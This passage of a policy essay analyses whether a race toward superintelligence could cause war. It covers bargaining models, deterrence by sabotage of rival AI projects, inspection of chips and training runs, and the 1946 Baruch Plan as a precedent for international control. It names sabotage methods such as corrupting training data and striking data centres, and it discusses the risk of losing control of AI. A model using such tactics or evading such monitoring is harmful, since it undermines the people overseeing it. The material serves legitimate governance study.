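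A state's AI is at least as hard to assess as its army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, notes that satellites can help measure a data centre but can't show what algorithms it is running. Spies can help, but assessment gets harder when companies keep their best models to themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state could demonstrate a new cyber-attack to prove its strength, but its rival would then fix the flaw that the attack exploited.

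### Does self-interest favour restraint?

Offensive realism, a theory associated with the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, gives the bleakest forecast. It holds that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so each seeks as much power as it can get and would dominate the rest if it could. If the theory is right, no great power would settle for an equal share of power while it had a chance to dominate. Tinnirello (2019), in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, connects the theory to AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for the point that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

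Fearon's argument leads to a similar result without assuming that anyone is greedy. It also allows that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if this saves it from attack, which offensive realism has trouble explaining. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to restrict missile defences, so each left itself open to the other's missiles. Offensive realism may describe what states want, but a state will often accept less when its rival can hurt it.

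Without an authority to enforce an agreement, restraint lasts only if neither side gains by cheating. The table continues the example, on the assumption that a state racing alone is sure to win unless the race ends in a disaster, which would leave both sides with nothing after the first period.

| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
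| 20 per cent | 2.5 each | 3.7 for the racer, 0.5 for the other | 2.1 each |
| 60 per cent | 2.5 each | 2.1 for the racer, 0.5 for the other | 1.3 each |

When the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but race if it expects the rival to race. In the example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk passes 50 per cent.

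In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They grant two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build it, that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, America's rivals would see its project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

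Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race. It might hide the project, but the scale of the construction and the energy use would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that no one would have time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever ran the system. All these dangers lower the value of racing alone.

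*Unifying the World through AI Dominance or through Consent* uses an illustrative game in which two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but its argument needs the 2 to go to the state that races.) On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough. But that result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 8, the state would need to see at least a one in three chance, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

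Another of their examples seems closer to how a government would think. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. But if inspectors could reduce the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

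Other models give different answers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, racing is the only rational strategy even when it might destroy everyone. Each state counts only the damage to itself and ignores the equal damage to its rival, so both deploy too early. The paper's remedy is to make the winner share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any enormous gain. But the winner would have to keep this promise after becoming dominant, and B couldn't rely on a promise of that kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Whether it does depends on the gap between the leader and the follower, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. Nobody can measure any of these well, so the models show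 which beliefs would lead a state to hold back but can't predict what states will do.

Inspection could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where an agreement holds. With the 20 per cent risk in the table, a state no longer gains by cheating if the other side has more than a 75 per cent chance of detecting it in time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because the largest data centres are easy to see. They draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected country.

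Katzke and Futerman expect this to be manageable because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That has become harder to believe since 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, so the same product can serve ordinary customers and help build its successor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises the related problem that verification slows the race while AI is in development but makes the last stage less stable. A state that is very close to winning has the most to gain from expelling the inspectors.

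### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't trust its rival and can't risk a war might still sabotage the rival's AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that if every state expects this, none will make the attempt.

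They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state would begin with spying, then covertly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. It could go on to open cyber-attacks on power and cooling systems, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Training runs are unpredictable, so a victim might not notice the early attacks. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

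The worked example shows why sabotage would be tempting. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of working, and success would leave B with 2 instead of 1. B's average gain is then 0.6. If there is one chance in fifty that A responds with a war that leaves B 20 worse off, the expected loss is 0.4 and sabotage is still worthwhile. If the chance is one in twenty-five, the expected loss is 0.8, and B does better to leave the project alone.

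Deterrence also requires A to expect B to notice. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start from the fact that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's own decision to invest in its military. They show that if rivals can see this decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If rivals can't see it, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present them with the result. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

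States can see each other's data centres but mostly can't see what happens inside them. A government can't tell whether a rival is using a huge new one to answer customers' questions or to train the system it fears. Mutual sabotage could therefore deter a race if states were open with each other, but without that openness it could lead to attacks on harmless data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. It also suggests putting data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance what would provoke each kind of attack.

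Sabotage might also give an advantage to whoever attacked first. Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can each shoot the other in the back. With the costs in the worked example, no division of the prize is safe if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A state that could cripple its rival's data centres and shield its own might have an advantage that large. Mutual assured destruction is stable only while each side could still retaliate after a first strike, and the AI version would need an equivalent capability.

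Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would act on such threats. Cyber-attacks might not do enough damage. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was nearly finished. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might provoke a similar response. Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems more likely to stop a visible sprint than the slow economic outgrowth that Sytsma models.

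Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't intend the standoff to last for decades. While it lasted, it would be an AI version of the nuclear balance, with no authority over the rivals and each able to ruin the other's plans. The joint off-switch they suggest goes further, because it would need an institution both sides agreed to.

### Can the leader make itself trustworthy?

The leader could try to solve the commitment problem before its rivals act. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy.

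A leading state would have trouble reassuring its rivals for two particular reasons. Penalties that look heavy today might not deter a country that AI had made far richer. The leader's intentions might also change, because new people take office and because power changes people, so a rival that believed the current American president could still worry about the next one.

Most of the usual ways to show good faith fail. Spending a lot of money on a friendly gesture proves little, since an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one and would pay too. Public promises work if someone will punish the leader for breaking them, but a dominant state could ignore foreign anger, and its own voters might not mind.

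Patell and Guest think collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked anyone. In the worked example, A gains 2 by breaking an equal division from the second period on, so the collateral would have to be worth more than 2, which is over 40 per cent of everything at stake. A dominant state might also take its chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its victim.

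The strongest option would be to make it impossible for a dominant state to trample the others. Developers might build AI systems that refuse to help with this, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But no one can yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have trouble checking that it would. The AI would also have to pass the same refusal on to every system it helped design.

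Patell and Guest also suggest measures that the United States could start on now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and tighten the rules on covert action, which can be kept from most of Congress indefinitely. A later American government could reverse all of these, just as Athens could go back on the oath its officials swore to Chalkis. The chips abroad would be harder to take back because a foreign country would hold them.

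A partial reassurance could still prevent a war. Suppose B expects an equal division in the first period, and thinks there is a chance k that A will then become dominant and take everything afterwards. Waiting is worth 2.5 − 2k to B and war is worth 2, so B waits if k is less than a quarter. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get one, and whether it would use it to trample them. A rival that thought each of these 60 per cent likely, given the one before, would put the chance of all three at about 22 per cent, and so would wait.

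*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that takes limited steps, short of war, to contain a rising one. Containment reduces what the rising state gains by feigning friendliness, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. A follower that builds up its own AI while it negotiates may therefore be easier to reassure than one that relies entirely on the leader's goodwill.

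Fearon mentions an older remedy from classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let the others make compensating gains. This reduced the others' incentive to attack. A leader in AI could do something similar by sharing models or computing power with its rivals. Sharing would be more convincing than a promise, because the rivals would already have what they needed to defend themselves.

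### Proposals to slow down, and what governments have said

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. This position differs from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman quote as calling for democracies to use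 AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

The waiting period bears on the commitment problem because it would turn a sudden jump in capability into a series of smaller steps. But the American lead over China is about four to nine months, so three 90-day waits would use it up even at the highest estimate, unless the Chinese companies waited too.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported the September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Trump's statements have varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press, and Rendall and colleagues quote him proclaiming that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In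 early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump's slogan describes the race in the worked example, where the winner takes everything after the first period. If Chinese leaders believe Washington sees the race this way, they have a reason to race or to sabotage, whatever they intended before.

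Rendall and colleagues think China had not intended to race to superintelligence. They find that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to get there first, and that the story of a race comes mostly from the United States. China's 2017 plan did aim for world leadership in AI by 2030, but that goal covered the whole industry. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A country that is behind has good reasons to favour international rules, so the offer is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

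Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because America might lose, because racing might provoke a war, and because humanity might lose control of AI. The third risk matters most to the decision, since it would leave even the winner with nothing. It also means that the least careful competitor could decide the outcome for everyone. They therefore recommend that countries share research on keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this research needs very little trust, because no state gains if its rival loses control.

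### Arms control or the beginning of a union

Amodei's plan is domestic regulation that would bind American companies but not the American government or anyone in China. Another country would benefit from it only while Congress kept it in force. Sharing safety research doesn't restrain anyone. A verified treaty of the kind Katzke and Futerman want would be arms control, because each government could check the other's compliance but neither would give up any authority.

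Deudney wouldn't see a sharp line between arms control and union. An AI treaty could add to the partial negarchy he sees in the Cold War's nuclear agreements. Because of the commitment problem, it is harder to make the restraint last once one party no longer needs it. The United States signed the 1972 treaty on missile defences with the Soviet Union, a rival of about equal strength. It withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. The withdrawal was legal, since the treaty allowed either party to leave with six months' notice.

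To pass this test, an agreement would have to give other countries control of something the leader needed before the leader pulled away. Chips held abroad or a joint off-switch could do this. If the largest AI systems could run only when several governments agreed, the arrangement would be close to the limited union that Deudney proposes for nuclear weapons. Neither Amodei's plan nor Trump's statements would give another country that kind of veto.

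## Whether a union can be led by its strongest member and stay a union

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to put them under international control. No other state has made such an offer while it alone had the most destructive weapon of its time. The negotiations with the Soviet Union failed, and both governments' reasons for drawing back would matter again if a country with a long lead in AI tried to found a union and join it as an equal member.

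### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

The idea of international control came from scientists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 that an arms race would follow unless they told the Soviet Union about the bomb and opened talks on controlling it. In January 1946 the State Department asked for a plan from a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as the most detailed scheme for international control that anyone in the United States produced.

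The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because an inspector at a national uranium plant would have to judge whether its owners wanted fuel or bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the mines and refineries and carry out every activity with military uses itself. Countries could still run power stations using material the Authority supplied. An inspector who found a national plant for making bomb material would not have to judge its purpose, because only the Authority could lawfully have such a plant.

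The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse by having the Authority spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no major power would be left far behind the others. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the Authority existed. As Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. The consultants also wanted to supply countries with "denatured" uranium that nobody could use in a bomb, which could never have worked because no such treatment exists.

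### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "an international law with teeth in it". Each of the five great powers could normally veto any penalty the Security Council proposed. Baruch wanted to remove this veto when a country broke its atomic promises, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

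He also set the order of events. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, which meant opening Soviet territory. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of the ones it had until the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw halfway through, having given up very little.

Suppose each side has 100 units of weapons and secrets to surrender over four stages. If Moscow gives up 40, 30, 20 and 10 while Washington gives up 0, 0, 10 and 90, then after the third stage Moscow has surrendered 90 units and Washington 10. If each gives up 25 at a time, the gap between them can never exceed 25 units. Baruch's schedule was closer to the first pattern. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American half of the bargain a "pinky promise".

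Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, countries that had them would destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The United States would have lost all its atomic weapons in the first stage, with no reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was building.

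The UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's principles on 30 December. A New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives the result as ten in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The count helps to explain Moscow's attachment to the veto, since without one it could expect to lose ten to two.

### Why neither government would sign

The historian Campbell Craig points out in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the United States knew about the Soviet atomic project, and that Stalin was aware of this. If he had signed the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have been in violation at once, with no veto to protect it. Soviet leaders also had to consider who would staff the Authority and supply the troops to punish a violator, and in 1946 only the United States could do either. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International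 Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Washington also had doubts. In February 1946 a radio journalist revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb project. Truman and his advisers feared that they would hand the bomb to an international agency and then discover that the Soviet Union had secretly built its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda.

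The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan is weak evidence about what a sincere offer could achieve. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and they warn that it is a single case. It is better evidence about how a leader makes offers, since the United States proposed to give up almost nothing until the Soviet Union had complied. The Soviet Union could also do better by waiting, since it tested its own bomb three years later. A follower that expects to catch up has little reason to accept rules drafted by the leader.

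### Why the monopoly did not become an empire

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who taught philosophy in New York, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that atomic weapons were safe only in the hands of one power, and that the choice was between a communist world empire and an American one. He therefore called for destroying the Soviet Union first, a position Deudney labels an "imperial" version of the case for world government. Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority that Russia would join, but in the late 1940s he argued more than once that the West should threaten war if Moscow refused. He later said he had expected Moscow to give way. A union formed through war or the threat of it would have been a conquest, even with a liberal constitution.

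The American government had several reasons to hold back. It had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947 and a little over a hundred in 1949. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, or the Red Army to lose its ability to overrun Western Europe. The United States had also cut its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later.

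The bomb was also a poor bargaining tool. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, came to support international control after finding that the monopoly did not help him in talks with the Soviets. In April 1950 the government policy paper NSC-68 rejected a preventive war, partly because it would not force Moscow to surrender and partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. Few officials had expected the monopoly to end soon, and the Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

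The United States showed some real restraint while it alone had the atomic bomb, but its government's own experts also expected a conquest to fail. Its abstention is therefore weak evidence that it was more restrained than other countries would have been, or of what it would do with a lead that made success likely. The monopoly did not give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it had few bombs and nobody to occupy Russia. AI could remove the shortage of bombs much more easily than the lack of people to occupy a country.

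### Craig's case that an American-led union would be American rule

Craig agrees with Deudney that anarchy and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist, but he thinks only a "Weberian" world state can solve the problem. The term comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Craig's argument against a union led by the United States depends on these claims:

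1. As long as several states hold nuclear weapons and no authority stands above them, a nuclear war is likely in the end.
2. States will disarm for good only if they are sure that nobody else has kept or can rebuild the weapons, because a few hidden missiles would be decisive against a disarmed opponent.
3. Only a world government with a monopoly of war-making weapons can give them that assurance, since a weaker body could not make a great power obey.
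4. Someone has to build this government and disarm the others, and only the United States has the means.
5. Russia and China would see an American-led authority as American rule, whatever its charter said, and would refuse to join.
6. A union without them would have to stay armed against them, so anarchy would continue and the union would need a strong centre of its own.

Inoguchi asked whether the United States would lead the way to world government but left the question open. Craig thinks only the United States could, and that the attempt would fail for that reason. He sees two ways to bring in the illiberal powers. One is to wait for them to become liberal, which is too slow for an urgent danger. The other is "nuclear primacy", in which the United States builds weapons and missile defences good enough to make Russia and China choose between joining and defeat. If that worked, it would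 produce an American world state. A decisive lead in AI would be a newer way to reach the same result.

Craig proposes a compromise in which the great powers recognise a common danger and set up a world state that none of them runs. They would have to do this before a nuclear war, since the survivors might see the case for world government too late. He takes the risk of tyranny seriously, but he would rather design safeguards for a real world state than rely on a union that cannot control nuclear weapons.

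The fourth claim is less plausible now than when Craig made it. He described the United States as a "hyperpower bestriding the world", which is hard to say of a country whose AI companies are only months ahead of China's. If two powers of similar strength founded an authority together, neither could fairly dismiss it as the other's empire. The fifth claim would then be much weaker, at least for those two powers.

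A bigger problem is that Craig's objection also applies to his own proposal. He asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new regime, and assumes it would not. But a world state acceptable to Moscow and Beijing would have to give them a large say, and Washington would have to hand it all its weapons. Craig relies on shared fear to overcome this, but in his own history, shared fear after the Cuban missile crisis led both superpowers to settle for deterrence. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, suggests that nuclear states cling to deterrence partly because it has become part of their identity, which would make fear a weaker motive for disarming than either Craig or Deudney supposes.

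Hans Morgenthau had already faced the same difficulty. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". By 1960 thermonuclear weapons and long-range missiles had changed his mind, and he thought only a world state with a monopoly of the worst weapons would be enough. Yet he never worked out a plan for creating one. He argued that rivals arm because they compete for power, so they would have to settle that competition before they could disarm. That left disarming alone or conquering the Soviet Union, and he could accept neither.

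Events since then give some reason to doubt Morgenthau's order of steps. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and the agreement helped end the Cold War. Limited disarmament can apparently come before a full settlement, though in that case the Soviets were already looking for a way out of the contest.

### A government with no outside enemy, and the problem of a cheat

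Deudney's answer to Craig relies on his distinction between a world government and a world state. States formed partly to counter outside threats, and an army that can hold off foreigners can also be used against the people who pay for it. A government of the whole planet would face no foreigners, so its founders could leave out the army, the usual instrument of tyranny.

Deudney also denies that members would have to be liberal. Lewis-Jones quotes him as arguing in 2019 that every state wants to survive, whatever its ideology, and that governments are far more likely to agree to verified arms cuts than to arm a central world body. Craig objects that Deudney and the political scientist G. John Ikenberry have elsewhere called for the worldwide triumph of liberal ideas. That objection is fair to Deudney's writings as a whole, but it doesn't apply to his arms control proposal, which a dictatorship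 could join.

But a member that cheated would be an enemy, though not a foreign one. If a state secretly rebuilt its bombs, a union without an army would have no way to stop it. Deudney relies on the hardened, monitored sites, from which each member could restore its deterrent if another cheated.

How well this works depends on timing. Let b be the time the cheat needs to build its weapons, d the time before the others notice, and r the time they then need to rebuild. The cheat has a monopoly for d + r − b. Suppose everyone needs 90 days to build. If a cheat starts work at its own monitored site and the others notice after a week, its monopoly lasts a week. If it works in secret and the others notice only when it has finished, its monopoly lasts 90 days. A longer build time makes a rash launch less likely, but it also lengthens a successful cheat's monopoly.

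Even a 90-day lead might not help a cheat much. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and could not turn it into an empire. As long as the cheat couldn't destroy the hardened sites, it would face retaliation later. This weakens Craig's second claim, because states that can rebuild do not need to be certain that nobody has hidden a bomb. But the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors who missed one in a hundred would miss 120, roughly as many as the United States had in 1949 and far more powerful. A cheat with that many could still do terrible damage, or threaten to, before anyone could reply.

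Cheating is harder to deal with in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate reliably, while AI has no obvious plateau. A state that rebuilds its deterrent is safe again even if the cheat has more bombs, but one that resumes AI research after a three-month pause is still three months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the cheat is ahead by a factor of 1.2, which hardly matters. If it doubles every month, the factor is eight, and the others may not get another chance. An AI union would therefore need either very fast detection or some way to limit how far a cheat can get before it is detected.

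### What a union over AI would have to control

The uranium and plutonium that Deudney's union would control give off radiation that inspectors can detect. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Members could register each chip at the factory and record every sale. But chips give off no distinctive signal, firms and households want them for ordinary purposes, and companies have already sold millions. China is also building its own chip industry, so a register that covered only TSMC would miss a growing share of chips.

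Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons AI is harder to control than atomic energy was. Private companies build it, it already earns a great deal of money, and the cost of entry is lower. In 1946 the United States could offer to shut down a secret state industry that had almost no civilian customers.

A union would next have to restrict large training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model. Members might have to announce any run above a certain size and get the others' approval. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested how inspectors could detect undeclared runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and its owner would have to show that the fingerprint matched a declared run.

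Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Sampling fails if the run uses unregistered chips. Detection also gets harder with time. If better training methods halve the computing power that a given ability requires every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in three years, and a cluster of that size is easier to hide. Baruch expected the boundary between dangerous and harmless atomic work to shift too, and asked for it to be re-examined constantly.

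Inspectors who only count chips learn little about what companies do with a finished model, so they would also need to see inside the laboratories. Bohr proposed open laboratories for atomic science, and Deudney has taken up the idea. The closest current proposal is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. In a union the evaluators would have to come from other members, so Chinese evaluators would work in San Francisco and American ones in Hangzhou. Each government would suspect, probably with good reason, that the other's evaluators were spying.

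Military uses of AI would be the hardest to check, because an army can install new software in a drone overnight. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered the other a way to check. Members could instead change their own institutions in parallel. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that the United States could let courts or a legal panel hold an off-switch over fully autonomous weapons. If every member adopted such a rule and let the others scrutinize it, they would restrain one another without creating a common enforcer, much as Deudney wants nuclear states to do by amending their constitutions.

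The members would also have to decide who, if anyone, builds the most powerful systems. Following Acheson and Lilienthal, they could forbid national projects and set up a joint laboratory. That would make cheating easier to recognise, since any rival project would be illegal. But Baruch argued that his proposed Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to spot misuse, and a laboratory that led the world in AI might gain a decisive advantage. Whoever controlled the laboratory could then command everyone else. Deudney avoids this by giving international bodies little or no armed force.

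A compromise would borrow the strategic balance of 1946. Members could spread the joint data centres among several countries and split the keys to the models, so that running them would require the agreement of, say, three members out of five. No single government would command the system, though the members would still depend on the few engineers who understood it.

### A coalition that binds itself and invites others in

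A union of every great power may be too much to ask for at the start, but Ikenberry offers another way to begin. In *After Victory* (2001) he asked what a state should do when it emerges from a major war much stronger than the others. It can dominate them, withdraw, or practise what he calls strategic restraint, which means tying itself to institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker states then have less reason to fear it and more reason to accept its leadership, and the leader keeps rules it likes after its strength declines. He thinks democracies do this best, because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby inside them.

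His main example is the order the United States built after 1945, which included the International Monetary Fund and NATO. This order has only loosely constrained the United States, which has enough votes in the Fund to block major decisions by itself. In 1971 Richard Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, which the monetary system relied on, without consulting his allies. Still, when France left NATO's military command in 1966, nobody forced it to stay, and the Americans withdrew their bases from French soil. Athens and the Soviet Union treated their allies more harshly.

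Suppose a leader can take 70 per cent of the yearly benefits it shares with its followers while it is dominant, and 40 per cent afterwards. If it binds itself, it gets 55 per cent throughout. Over thirty years, a leader that expects to dominate for only ten does better to bind itself, because it gets the equivalent of 16.5 years' total benefits instead of 15. The two choices are equal if it expects to dominate for fifteen years. A leader that expects to dominate for twenty-five would get 19.5 by refusing, so it has no selfish reason for restraint. Ikenberry's bargain therefore depends on the leader expecting to decline, and a leader that thought AI had given it a permanent advantage would not expect to.

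Lewis-Jones makes a different complaint, that Ikenberry's order never included Russia or China. Its members are safe from one another but depend on nuclear deterrence against everyone else. He thinks an order that leaves out the other great nuclear powers doesn't address the danger that matters most.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", a harsher version of the idea applied to AI. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its remaining opponents decided it was better to stop competing.

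By 2026 his account had changed in tone and partly in substance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he still wants the coalition to share chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries, but he puts more weight on attracting others. Members would defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject the use of AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. In September he added a further step, in which democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify the other side's compliance.

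A country that declined to join this coalition would lose access to the best chips and face a group that, in Amodei's words, aims to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained such an advantage. To join, China would have to give up surveillance methods its rulers consider necessary to their survival. They would probably see the invitation as Stalin saw Baruch's, as a demand to open up first and trust the Americans later.

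For countries that want to join, the offer is much better. A democracy such as Canada or Japan gets chips and protection without changing its constitution. But the promise that each member keeps full authority over its own affairs also applies to the United States. If Washington cut off the other members' chips or broke the rules on repression, they could only threaten to leave. If a union requires rules that bind its strongest member, the coalition would be a hegemony with generous terms unless its members gave some common body the power to block Washington's actions.

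### How strong the leader can be

Some unions have bound their strongest member. In 1787 Virginia had about a fifth of the American population, more than any other state. Its delegates proposed basing representation in both houses of Congress on population, which would have favored Virginia. The smaller states refused, and Virginia got two senators, the same as Delaware. It still led the union, and four of the first five presidents were Virginians. But it could not have overpowered the other states, as they knew. Two stronger leaders were less constrained: Prussia, with three-fifths of Germany's people, secured a veto over constitutional changes, and Athens, with most of the Delian League's ships, turned the league into an empire.

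These three cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that a union can survive a strong leader as long as the other members together are stronger. A state with a decisive strategic advantage is by definition stronger than the others combined, so no promise it made would be enough, and it would have to hand over some of its strength.

According to Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries had 10 per cent. The United States would have to put a third of its clusters under other countries' control to fall to half of the world's total. In a coalition of every country except China, it would have 88 per cent of the coalition's computing power and would have to give up control of about 43 per cent of its clusters to fall to half.

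Amodei's plan to share chips and chip-making machines freely within the coalition would move some way in this direction. How far would depend on whether members built data centres that Washington could not switch off. The American companies that own most of the clusters would also have to agree or be forced to. Oppenheimer and the other consultants proposed a similar transfer, which would have spread atomic plants among the major powers. Baruch kept that clause in his speech but put the survey of Soviet uranium ahead of it.

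## What would make either order legitimate

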